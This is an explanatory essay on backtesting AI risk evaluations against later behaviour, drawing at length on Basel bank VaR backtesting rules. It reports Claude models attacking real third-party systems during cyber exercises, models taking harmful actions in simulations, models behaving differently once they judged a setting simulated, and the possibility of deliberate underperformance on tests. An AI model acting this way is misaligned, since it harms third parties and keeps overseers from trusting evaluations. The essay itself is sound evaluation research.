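# Backtesting dangerous capability evaluations against later observed AI behaviour

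## What does it mean to backtest an AI evaluation?

A backtest compares forecasts, fixed in advance, with what later happened. Banks backtest their models of trading losses, and regulators make a bank hold more capital when its losses exceed the forecast too often. Companies that build AI models test what a new model could do and how it tends to act, to help them decide whether to release it and under what restrictions. These tests imply a forecast, usually unstated, that the model will do no worse in use than it did in testing. Backtesting an AI evaluation means checking that forecast against the model's later behaviour.

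For example, in February 2026, around the time the developer Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the risk that the model's own autonomous actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The assessment excluded harm that people cause on purpose. Anthropic's sabotage risk report put the risk at "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in March and agreed with the conclusion, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak.

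Then, in August, Anthropic reviewed old test transcripts and found that an early version of the same model had broken into third parties' systems in January. The model was doing a cybersecurity exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open. Three other Claude models had attacked real systems in similar exercises. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

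So was the February verdict wrong, or was Anthropic unlucky?

It is hard to say whether the break-in counts against the February verdict of "very low" risk. Read strictly, the verdict holds, because it concerned catastrophe and a break-in during a test was not one. A single bad event also doesn't refute a forecast that allowed for rare bad events. And because the break-in happened before the forecast, it can't count as an outcome. It was evidence in Anthropic's own transcripts that nobody had found. Still, the case for "very low" would presumably have been argued differently had the break-in been known.

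METR's reviewers had also relied informally on later events. They wrote that they would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. That is a sensible way to update and amounts to a crude backtest, but it counts only the incidents that somebody has noticed. The January break-in, which happened in testing rather than public use, took about seven months to surface.

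### What developers test for

Most later work relies on a distinction drawn in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable serious harm, such as finding and exploiting a hole in a company's network. A propensity evaluation, which the paper calls an alignment evaluation, tests how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do when pushed. It might test whether the model resists shutdown or pursues goals that no one gave it. The two kinds of evaluation can give different results. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies gives the examples of an obedient model that helps a malicious user and a model that breaks the rules while trying to be helpful.

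Capability and propensity results affect the release decision differently. Shevlane and colleagues proposed, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. A developer can still release a model after a worrying capability result, but it needs strong controls against misuse and strong evidence from propensity evaluations that the model will behave as intended. A developer that lacks either can hold the model back or release it on a smaller scale.

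Developers act on capability results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

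Propensity results have had less influence, at least once. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying of its four incidents, one with extra training meant to teach it appropriate boundaries and one without. The version without the extra training did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that dropping the extra training was a mistake.

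For models that do not exist yet, developers use precursor evaluations, which test for a simpler ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model that cannot do basic programming will probably not write complicated code with a hidden back door. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure in which evaluators work out how a future model could cause harm, identify the abilities that should appear first, design proxy tasks for those abilities, and try to get the current model to do them. If the model fails, development continues until the next round of tests.

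Precursor evaluation depends on the simple ability appearing well before the dangerous one. If both appear together, or the dangerous one appears before the next scheduled test, the warning comes too late. This kind of evaluation is explicitly a form of forecasting, and Barnett and Thiergart allowed that evaluators might earn some confidence in it by building a good track record, but wrote in 2024 that "currently these track records do not exist".

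### Why a test cannot show that an ability is absent

A model's score depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to draw out the model's full ability.

The effort put into an evaluation can greatly change its result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example involving buffer overflows, a common programming flaw that lets an attacker write data where it does not belong. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that hands a model tools and feeds the results back, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Treating the original 5% as the model's upper limit would have underestimated it by a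 factor of twenty.

A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, and no later finding can overturn that. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it, and there is no principled way to tell which. Evaluations therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper bound. Even the lower bound is limited to the kind of task tested. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real attackers don't choose their problems from it. A test that has become too easy for strong models also can't distinguish between them. In August 2026, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased internal model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

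Barnett and Thiergart think the lower-bound argument is very damaging for evaluations of models that might act against their developers, since such a model could underperform on purpose or use abilities that no tester had found. They think it is less damaging for evaluations of misuse, where testers don't need to reach the model's true limit and need only get more out of it than the people who would misuse it. Testers could in principle do this if they can retrain the model, or work with a version that has had no safety training, while the public gets monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, and testers lose their advantage if somebody steals the model.

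The lower-bound argument rules out certifying that a model is safe, but it still allows forecasts, which only need probabilities. Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed attempt is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing. Still, a skilled team that tries for a month and fails has learned something. How much it has learned depends on the share of past cases in which outsiders later got a model to do what its testers could not. Somebody could count those cases, and the lower-bound argument is a good reason to keep a record of how past forecasts turned out.

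### Reliability, validity and prediction

People who say that an evaluation "works" can mean different things. A driving test is reliable if two examiners grade the same learner alike. It is valid in the ordinary sense if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which is control of a car and not familiarity with the streets around the test centre. It has predictive validity if the drivers who pass go on to have fewer crashes. Agreement between examiners cannot show this, so someone has to check how often those drivers later crash.

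AI evaluations can go wrong on any of these counts. A small difference between two scores may be noise, which is roughly how Anthropic read the gap between its two versions of Mythos 5. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model may use shortcuts to find the right answers on a multiple-choice benchmark. The score then overstates the skill the benchmark is named after.

A benchmark can be perfectly repeatable and still fail to predict behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that tests before deployment often fail to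 predict behaviour in the real world.

Anthropic found the same gap when it tried to recreate its own incidents. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. These rates are useful for ranking the models, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems, and it says that building alignment tests that give a representative picture of deployed behaviour is an open research problem.

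A backtest can assess only an evaluation's predictive validity, and what should count as the later event depends on the type of evaluation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a demonstration of ability reveals little by itself about when a system will attempt the task, or whether its deployment permits the harm. The absence of an attack therefore doesn't show that a capability evaluation was wrong to find a dangerous ability, or that a reassuring one was right. Capability evaluations should instead be compared with what people later got the model to do, and propensity evaluations with how often the model misbehaved in use.

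### Why most reports cannot be scored

To score a forecast, we need to know the event, the probability the forecaster gave it, and the period the forecast covers. A bank's value-at-risk figure includes all three, since it is the loss that the bank has a 1% chance of exceeding on the next trading day. Published AI evaluations rarely include all this information.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the company's deployed models. The February 2026 verdict on Opus 4.6 used almost the same words. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update, on a stronger model named Claude Mythos Preview, again put the risk at very low, though higher than for earlier models. The August verdict was "low". The stated risk rose over this period, but the verdicts gave no probability or end date, and hardly anything short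 of a catastrophe could have counted against them. Reviewers could criticize the reasoning but could not check the forecasts against results. In a separate review, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported another "very low" verdict from February, on the risk of AI automating research and development.

The August change is also odd. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's 2026 commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic still held that its specific claims supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. A numerical forecast would not separate the two, because a forecaster who doubts her own argument should change her probability, and others will judge her by that probability.

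Suppose one forecaster had given a 1% chance, and another a 20% chance, that an Anthropic model would break into a real system during testing in 2026 (the figures are invented). The break-ins would then have been twenty times as probable on the second forecast. This would count against the first forecaster, but it would not show that she was incompetent, since things with a 1% chance do happen. A few more misses of the same kind would make bad luck an unlikely explanation. This calculation can't be done with "very low" and "low", so nobody can say whether Anthropic was wrong in February or just unlucky.

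Benchmark scores are numbers, but they don't predict a specific event outside the test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduced safety to pass or fail rates, treating the frequency of failure on the test as a calibrated probability. That frequency doesn't give the probability of failure in use, because users do not draw their requests from a test set. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of the dangerous requests in a benchmark. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, that score implies 20 harmful answers per million conversations, but if only one in 100,000 does, it implies 0.2. A forecast therefore also needs the base rate, meaning how often something (here, a dangerous request) occurs in a given population of uses. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark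 designers include estimates of base rates from real use.

Developers have a reasonable excuse for describing risk in words, since any probability they gave for a catastrophe would be largely a guess. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give the kind of quantified assurance that mature safety-critical industries often require. But if developers attached a probability and a date to each guess, the guesses could be compared with what happened, and over enough releases this would show how good they were. Bengio and colleagues write that there is currently no established mechanism for validating developers' pre-release decisions about how much risk to accept.

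## How do bank regulators count exceptions and penalise models?

Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have checked a risk forecast called value-at-risk (VaR) against results.

Suppose a bank's traders hold a mixture of shares and bonds when markets close on Monday. The bank takes the price movements from each of the last 500 trading days and works out what they would do to Monday's holdings. The movements from five of those days, or 1% of them, would cause a loss of more than $10 million, so the bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million. If the bank loses more than that on Tuesday, it has one exception, whether the loss is $12 million or $200 million.

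Bankers call this method historical simulation. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) studied five large American banks and found that three used it in its standard form.

### The 1996 rule

In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, central banks and supervisors from different countries agree on standards. In January 1996 the Committee allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. This gave banks a reason to underestimate their VaR, since a lower VaR means less capital. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) therefore added a backtest, with a penalty for models that do badly.

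The capital requirement starts from a VaR for a ten-day period, which the bank multiplies by at least 3. With a multiplier of 3, a bank with a ten-day VaR of $30 million must hold roughly $90 million. The backtest uses one-day forecasts because over ten days traders change their holdings so much that the forecast no longer describes what the bank owns. One-day forecasts also give the supervisor about 250 results a year, compared with 25 from separate ten-day periods.

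Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the most recent twelve months. A correct model should produce 2.5 on average. The count puts the bank in one of three zones:

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Addition to the multiplier of 3 | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | none | 89.22% (for four) |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 95.88% |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 98.63% |
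| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 99.60% |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 99.89% |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 99.97% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 99.99% (for ten) |

The zone boundaries are based on the last column. If the model is accurate, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, and if the days are also independent, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is then C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. This gives 8.1% for no exceptions (0.99^250) and 6.7% for five. The chance of k or fewer exceptions first passes 95% at five, where the yellow zone begins, and first reaches 99.99% at ten, where the red zone begins.

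An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of landing in the yellow zone or worse. The chance is higher than 5% because the cumulative probability for five exceptions includes the case of exactly five, which already counts as yellow. An accurate model reaches the red zone about 0.03% of the time.

The Committee chose the size of each addition to bring the model roughly back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, and raising a multiplier of 3 in the same proportion adds about 0.40.

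Real trading losses have fatter tails than the normal distribution, meaning that extreme days are more common. The Committee wrote that this was an important factor in its choice of increments, but its effect is hard to see, because the same normal calculation gives 0.53, 0.65, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.99 for six to ten exceptions, which is almost exactly the scale in the rule.

### Why there is no single pass mark

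A simpler rule would pick one number and fail every model that reaches it. The Committee rejected this after working out how often such a rule would be wrong. It could be wrong by rejecting an accurate model or by accepting one whose VaR covers too few days. Its error rates for three possible cut-offs are:

| Reject the model at | Accurate model (99%) rejected | 98% model accepted | 97% model accepted | 95% model accepted |
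|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

With a cut-off of five, the rule fails about one accurate model in nine and still passes about one in eight of the models with 97% coverage. Moving the cut-off to seven nearly eliminates the false alarms but passes more than a third of the 97% models. No cut-off keeps both errors low. Even a model with 95% coverage, which produces five times as many exceptions as it should, stays out of the red zone about a fifth of the time.

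Under a normal distribution, a bank's VaR, and the capital that depends on it, would be nearly 25% larger with accurate 99% coverage than with 97% coverage, because the 99% loss is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97% loss is 1.88.

The Committee's three zones are a response to this problem. Four exceptions or fewer are unremarkable, ten or more are almost impossible to explain by chance, and for numbers in between the supervisor asks for more information. The Committee admitted that the test had limited power to tell good models from bad ones, but still preferred a clear, imperfect rule to "a purely judgmental standard". AI developers now use more or less that kind of standard when they judge a risk to be "very low". Later statistical tests extract more information from the same data, but they are still limited by the small number of observations.

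### How much room the supervisor has

In the yellow zone, the 1996 rule put the burden of proof on the bank. The multiplier would normally go up unless the bank could show that its model was fundamentally sound, for example by breaking the results down by trading unit to find where the exceptions came from. The Committee also told banks to document and explain every exception, and it sorted the possible explanations into four classes.

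The most serious class concerns the basic integrity of the model. An overseas office may be reporting its positions incorrectly, or the computer may be dividing by 250 when it should divide by 225. The penalty should apply in these cases, and if the problem is severe, the supervisor should consider forbidding the bank to use the model. A model may also be sound but imprecise, perhaps because it leaves out some of the interest rates that affect the bank's holdings. All models are somewhat imprecise, but the supervisor should impose the penalty if one bank's model seems more prone to this problem than others.

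Another class covers bad luck and unexpected markets. Prices may move more than the model predicted, or prices that usually move separately may fall together. The Committee said it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", and it did not think a bank needed to redesign its model because of volatility that nearly all models would miss. The last class covers trading during the day, when the bank may have changed its positions after making the forecast and lost money on them.

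The allowance for unexpected markets is the weak point, because almost any exception involves a price movement that the model rated as unlikely, and so a bank can nearly always offer this explanation. A count of exceptions can't show whether a better model would have given that movement a higher probability, so the supervisor has to decide.

A bank in the red zone loses most of its chance to argue. The supervisor should automatically raise the multiplier from 3 to 4 and start an investigation. The Committee allowed leniency only for a major regime shift, when the volatility of many markets changes at once. Ten exceptions in a fortnight may then all have the same cause, which breaks the assumption that each day is an independent test. In that case the supervisor might simply tell the bank to update its model as fast as it can. The Committee wanted this leniency kept for the most extraordinary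 circumstances.

### Which result to compare with the forecast

A VaR figure calculated on Monday evening covers the bank's holdings at that time. Tuesday's actual profit or loss also includes the day's trading and fees from customers, so it doesn't quite match what the bank forecast. Heavy trading can cause an exception that has nothing to do with the model, and steady fee income can offset a loss on Monday's holdings that should have counted as an exception.

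The alternative is a hypothetical result, which is what the bank would have made or lost if it had left Monday's holdings alone. This tests the VaR calculation more cleanly. The Committee thought actual results were useful too, because they can expose risks that a correctly calculated VaR misses, and in 1996 it urged banks to develop both kinds of backtest. The Basel Committee's *MAR99 Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the current standard, requires both, and the supervisor uses the higher count of exceptions. Both results now exclude fees and commissions.

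### The rule today

Regulators still use the zones, with yellow renamed amber, but the capital calculation has changed. Under the Basel Committee's *MAR33 Internal models approach*, banks calculate capital from expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, instead of from VaR. Unlike VaR, expected shortfall reflects how large the losses are in those worst cases. The multiplier starts at 1.5, and the backtest can add up to 0.5.

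Supervisors still backtest the one-day 99% VaR. The Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach*, whose effective date was delayed to January 2023, keeps the multiplier at 1.50 for up to four exceptions. Five, six, seven, eight and nine exceptions raise it to 1.70, 1.76, 1.83, 1.88 and 1.92 respectively, and ten or more raise it to 2.00. These increases are proportionally almost the same as in 1996. Five exceptions still raise this part of a bank's capital requirement by about 13%, and ten raise it by a third.

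The wording is firmer than in the 1996 text, however. In the amber zone the supervisor "will impose" the higher requirement, whereas the 1996 text set out a general presumption that it would. In the red zone the supervisor must either raise the multiplier or forbid the model. A day on which the bank can't produce either the VaR or the result counts as an exception, so missing data can't lower a bank's count.

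The bigger change is that each trading desk, a team that trades a particular range of products, now has its own backtest. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Both limits are 4.8 times the number an accurate model would produce on average. The desk must then use the standardised approach, the regulators' own formula, for all its positions.

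Desks must also pass a test that compares the daily profits and losses from their risk models with the hypothetical results from the bank's main pricing systems. If the rank correlation between the two falls below 0.7, or their distributions differ too much, the desk can no longer use its model, however few exceptions it has had. If approved desks account for less than 10% of the bank's total capital requirement for market risk, the whole bank loses permission to use internal models.

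### The 2007 to 2009 crisis

The financial crisis was the first severe test of the rule. O'Brien and Szerszen had daily forecasts and results for their five banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Until June 2007 the banks had almost no exceptions, because their VaR figures were roughly twice what correct coverage required.

After June 2007 the exceptions came in clusters. Three of the banks had them on 2.7% to 4% of days, one on 5% and one on 10%. Over a year of 250 days, these rates amount to about 7 to 25 exceptions, compared with an expected 2.5. The figures probably understate the number of exceptions, because the recorded results included fee income.

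Over the whole period, though, four of the five banks had an exception rate that did not differ significantly from 1%, because the quiet years and the bad ones averaged out. Those four banks would have passed a simple count over the full record, even though almost every exception fell in the months when the forecasts mattered most. The Basel rule counts only the last twelve months, which avoids some of this averaging, but it does not account for clustering within those months.

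A bank's exception count could rise very suddenly. In the third quarter of 2007 the Swiss bank UBS reported 16 exceptions at 99%, its first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*. Its backtests had given no warning in nearly nine years. The finance scholar Jorion noted that UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage-backed securities in 2007 alone. A later *Risk* article, *Exceptions to the rule*, concluded that exceptions cannot predict a bank's failure or distress. That conclusion is fair, but the backtest is only meant to judge one-day forecasts.

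The exceptions seem to have been partly due to bad modelling, not just bad luck. The banks used an average of about three years of price history and added new data about a month late on average. At two of them, VaR rose only very slowly while large losses continued. O'Brien and Szerszen ran a GARCH model, a standard statistical method that raises its estimate of volatility soon after large movements, on the same banks' past profits and losses. It also had too many exceptions, but fewer than the banks did, and they did not cluster. An already available method would therefore have adjusted faster, though a bank could not have used it to see which of its holdings were causing the risk.

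### March 2020

When markets crashed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, supervisors decided that the exceptions were mostly not the banks' fault. The fullest account is *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (2021), by Abboud, Anderson and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve, which was one of the supervisors involved.

Nine of the largest American banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. An accurate model would average about 0.6 in a quarter. The American rule still used the 1996 multipliers, and without relief the exceptions would have raised the banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion. Regulators first held each bank's multiplier at its end-2019 level, then stopped counting exceptions from 6 to 27 March. They still counted exceptions outside those dates, which they attributed mostly to month-end valuation adjustments and to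 risks particular to one bank.

They had two reasons. First, a higher requirement would have taken effect just as banks were losing money on their holdings. Banks might then have cut back lending and trading, which would have deepened the crisis. Regulators call a rule with this effect procyclical. Second, the models did not look defective. Abboud and colleagues tested several textbook models on a simple mixture of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best had 6 exceptions in the quarter and the worst had 11, so the banks' 6.3 on far more complicated holdings was respectable. On 12 March the VIX, an index of expected share price volatility, rose by 24.9 points, whereas it had risen by more than 7 points on only 1% of days during the 2007 to 2009 crisis.

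This comparison shows only that the banks did about as well as a good simple model, not that their forecasts were adequate. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that banks tend to set VaR cautiously, which may have kept their number of exceptions down. Their simulations also suggest that prompt updates mattered, since a GARCH model with current data and regular updates had 6 exceptions, while one with week-old data and settings from 2019 had 11.

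The choice of outcome also mattered. The American rule uses hypothetical results, and the banks did badly on that measure. Their actual trading results were positive, because customers were trading heavily and profits on new positions exceeded losses on old ones. A bank could therefore make money through the crash and still have enough exceptions for a penalty.

Other supervisors gave relief in different ways. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the penalty by holding less capital against risks that their VaR models leave out. The ECB (2020), the euro area's central bank and banking supervisor, lowered a separate part of the multiplier, one that supervisors set at their discretion.

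The relief was probably sensible, and the 1996 rule allowed for something like it. But most exceptions happen in crises, as the earlier record shows, so supervisors who exclude those exceptions have few left to count. A bank that expects relief also has less reason to prepare its model for the next crisis.

### When the losses are too rare to count

Trading is well suited to backtesting because every working day brings a new forecast and a new result. Banks also lose money through fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and mistakes, which regulators group as operational risk. These losses are usually small but occasionally enormous, and in that respect they are closer than daily trading losses to the harms AI developers worry about most.

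For some years the Basel Committee let banks model operational risk too. *OPE30 Advanced Measurement Approaches* required a standard comparable to 99.9% confidence over one year. This meant that a bank had to estimate an annual loss it would exceed only once in a thousand years, using as little as five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the approach. Backtesting can't usefully check an estimate of such a rare loss. Even if the bank's losses actually exceeded the estimate once a century, it would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without an exception.

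Regulators acknowledged in the rules that estimates from loss data could be unreliable where a bank had seen few losses and the distribution had a heavy tail. They suggested that banks might then rely more on experts' scenarios. Banks also had to use data on other firms' losses. In *Uphill struggle*, the operational risk specialist Mignola argued that measuring risk to the 99.9% standard was impossible.

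In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw the models. It called them unduly complex and said they had produced excessive variation in banks' calculations and too little capital at some banks (Basel Committee, 2016). Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) added that the wide range of modelling practices made banks hard to compare and had eroded confidence in their reported capital. Euromoney's *Regulation* reported that the final rules required banks to use a standard formula. The formula the Committee proposed in 2016 combined a measure of the bank's size and business, taken from its accounts, with its past operational losses.

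The lack of a backtest was surely connected to the decision, though the Committee did not list it among its reasons. When two banks with similar businesses produce very different VaR figures, a year of results gives some indication of which is wrong. A year of results could not do the same for a once-in-a-thousand-years loss, so when banks disagreed about one, the supervisor had only their arguments to go on.

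Withdrawing the models didn't make the risk easier to measure. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the proposed formula on hypothetical and realistic cases and found that it responded poorly to changes in a bank's risk. Its results also generally varied more between banks than those of the models it was to replace, even though excessive variation was one of the Committee's complaints about the models.

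The Committee has kept some models that it can't backtest. Banks with approved trading desks must still model the risk that companies and governments whose bonds or shares they hold will default, again at 99.9% over a year. The current standard states that "robust direct validation" of these models by ordinary backtesting "will not be possible". One difference from operational risk may be that parts of a default model can be checked. Banks must estimate each borrower's chance of default from at least five years of historical data, and defaults across many borrowers are common enough to count. For the model as a whole, the Committee tells banks and supervisors to rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios, and requires these to go beyond the range of past events.

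## How could the same rule be written for an AI evaluation?

Each part of the banking rule has some equivalent in AI, but several of the matches are poor.

| Part of the rule | Bank | AI evaluation | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded | A limit on harmful behaviour, ability or incidents, with a stated chance of being exceeded | Good, if the developer states the chance |
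| Outcome | The day's profit or loss | Harmful replies, a successful attempt at a task, or an incident | Loose, because graders make mistakes and incidents can go unnoticed |
| Observation unit | One trading day | One forecast about one release | Poor, because releases are few |
| Outcome window | The next trading day | Weeks for a rate, months for an ability or an incident | Fair for rates, poor for the rest |
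| Exception | A loss larger than the VaR | An outcome worse than the limit | Good, if the limit is precise |
| Penalty | A higher capital multiplier | Stronger safeguards, or a slower release | Poor, because no capital requirement exists to raise |

Each forecast counts as one observation, however many replies the developer grades to check it. If a developer grades a million replies after release to test a forecast about one rate, those replies can produce at most one exception. The developer can get more observations by publishing separate limits for many kinds of misbehaviour. The Basel Committee tells supervisors how to recalculate its zones for other sample sizes, and the same method works here. With 20 limits, each with a 5% chance of being exceeded, the amber zone would start at three exceptions and the red zone at six. This assumes that the 20 outcomes are independent, which is doubtful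 when they all concern one model.

The penalty is harder to adapt to an AI evaluation. A bank's multiplier directly affects how much capital it must hold, but raising a limit on harmful replies from 12 to 15 changes nothing unless the release decision depends on that limit. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying benchmark results by a safety margin to allow for gaps in the test and changes in use. A regulator could increase a developer's margin after too many exceptions, and require stronger safeguards whenever the adjusted result exceeded a threshold set in advance.

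### Three forecasts from one cyber evaluation

A hypothetical developer tests a new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. It reruns 200,000 past conversations through the model with its safeguards on, and 16 of the replies give working help with an attack, or 8 per 100,000. It also builds a practice network like a mid-sized company's and asks a version of the model without safeguards to take control of it unaided. The model fails all 100 attempts. Many developers would report this as "low" cyber risk, but the same results can support three forecasts that can be checked.

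A rate forecast puts a limit on how often something happens, in the form "at most x cases per 100,000 responses". For example, a developer whose best estimate is 8 might set the limit at 12 because it sees a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. If the rate measured after release is above 12, it counts as an exception. This is very close to a bank's VaR, except that a bank knows its daily loss, while a developer has to estimate its rate from a sample. The rate in a small sample could exceed the limit by chance, so the rule should also specify how many responses to grade.

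A capability ceiling is a forecast that no one will elicit ability T within a certain time at budget B. Here the developer forecasts that no one will get the model to take over the practice network within six months for $50,000 or less, and gives this a 10% chance of being wrong. One success counts as an exception. But a success can occur only if people try, and perhaps no capable team will. The developer or a regulator could pay for a minimum number of serious attempts. If nobody makes them, the missing result could count as an exception, as it does for banks.

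An incident forecast puts an upper limit, p, on the probability of an event of severity S or worse within the window. No test measures this probability directly, so the developer estimates it from its test results, its safeguards and past attacks. For example, it might estimate at most a 2% chance that attackers will use the model to cause more than $10 million of damage within six months. Damage above that amount within the six months would count as an exception. Under the banking rule, by contrast, the regulator fixes the probability at 1% and the bank supplies the size of the loss. Since developers would give different probabilities for different models, the expected number of exceptions is the sum of those probabilities, which is one for fifty releases at 2% each.

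Ceilings and incident forecasts resemble the capability thresholds and outcome-based thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Capability thresholds are currently easier to measure than quantitative estimates of risk, but may not reflect how people will use a model after release. Outcome-based thresholds start from the harm to be avoided and the ways a model could contribute to it.

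Suppose that six months later the results are as follows.

| Forecast | Test result | Limit | What happened | Exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 8 per 100,000 in replayed conversations | 12 per 100,000 | 75 harmful replies in a sample of 500,000, or 15 per 100,000 | Yes |
| Capability ceiling | No success in 100 attempts | No success within six months for $50,000 | An outside security firm succeeded in the fourth month for $20,000 | Yes |
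| Incident | No direct test | 2% chance of an attack causing over $10 million of damage | No known attack of that size | No |

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the first exception. If the true rate were exactly 12, a sample of this size would contain 75 or more harmful replies only about 3% of the time. On the ceiling, an outside firm got more out of the model for $20,000 than the developer's own team had. The lack of an incident is very weak evidence, since a forecast of a 20% chance of an incident would also have implied an 80% chance of six months without one.

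A developer whose stated chances were accurate would break both of the first two limits 0.5% of the time if the forecasts were unrelated. The forecasts are probably related, because underestimating the model's skill would affect both, but even then the figure could not exceed 5%. Breaking both limits is enough reason for a regulator to ask for an explanation, but not to conclude from one release that the developer's evaluations are bad.

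### What the developer must fix in advance

A developer that waits until after release to settle the details can nearly always interpret its forecast as correct. Banks avoid many arguments over interpretation because they measure outcomes in money. Before release, an AI developer has to choose its categories, grading method, time window and severity scale, and agree on who will settle disputes.

OpenAI had to make most of these choices when it forecast how often its GPT-5.4 model would misbehave. It used deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe 20 categories of misbehaviour, which they fixed before looking at the outcomes. They also wrote a rule for deciding when a misbehaviour was new rather than a variety of one on the list. Without such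 a rule, a developer could put an embarrassing new misbehaviour under an existing category, or leave it out because no category fitted.

They used the same automated grader, with the same instructions, on the simulated and the real conversations. This makes the comparison fair, but the grader can still be wrong. If it misses half of all harmful replies both before and after release, the forecast can look excellent while the true rate is twice as high as reported. People therefore need to check the grader's accuracy separately. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the grader's exact version, instructions and scoring rubric, because even small changes in wording may alter its judgments.

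OpenAI's window ran from 7 to 21 days after release. The choice of window matters because Williams and colleagues found that, for many categories, misbehaviour rates varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. A developer who could choose the window after the fact could pick a fortnight with favourable results.

Measures of severity are less developed. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Other fields have standard scales, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws and the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine. Damage in dollars works for the cyber example, but it would be a poor measure of the harm from a model encouraging someone's delusions.

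Developers' safety policies often don't supply the missing numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic's risk indicators weren't clearly linked to particular tests or quantitative thresholds. The safeguards Anthropic promised for higher risk levels had no numerical thresholds either.

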